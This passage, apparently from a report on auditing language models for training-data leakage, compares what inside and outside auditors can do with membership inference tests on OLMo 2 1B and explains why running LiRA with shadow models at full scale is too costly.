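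The inside auditor can also repeat the last stage of training from a saved copy of the model, leaving out the texts in question. For OLMo 2 1B, this stage covers only about 1% of the training tokens. An outsider can do the same only if the developer has published the saved copy, the data and the training code. The results with the reordered version of OLMo assume access to exactly the same data, so an outsider who has to reconstruct the mixture would probably do worse.

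Developers usually train a model further after pre-training, for example to follow instructions. In the OLMo experiment, this further training lowered the AUC from 0.767 to 0.697. An inside auditor can test the model before this training, while an outsider may have access only to the released version.

Even a developer would find it hard to repeat all of pre-training many times. The 128 largest shadow models trained by Hayes and colleagues processed about 2.6 trillion tokens in total, less than OLMo 2 1B alone. Running LiRA with 128 shadow models on OLMo's full training data would mean processing more than 500 trillion tokens. The developer could train many small shadow models instead, but Hayes and colleagues' results varied so irregularly with model size that a test on small models can't reliably predict how much a large one leaks.
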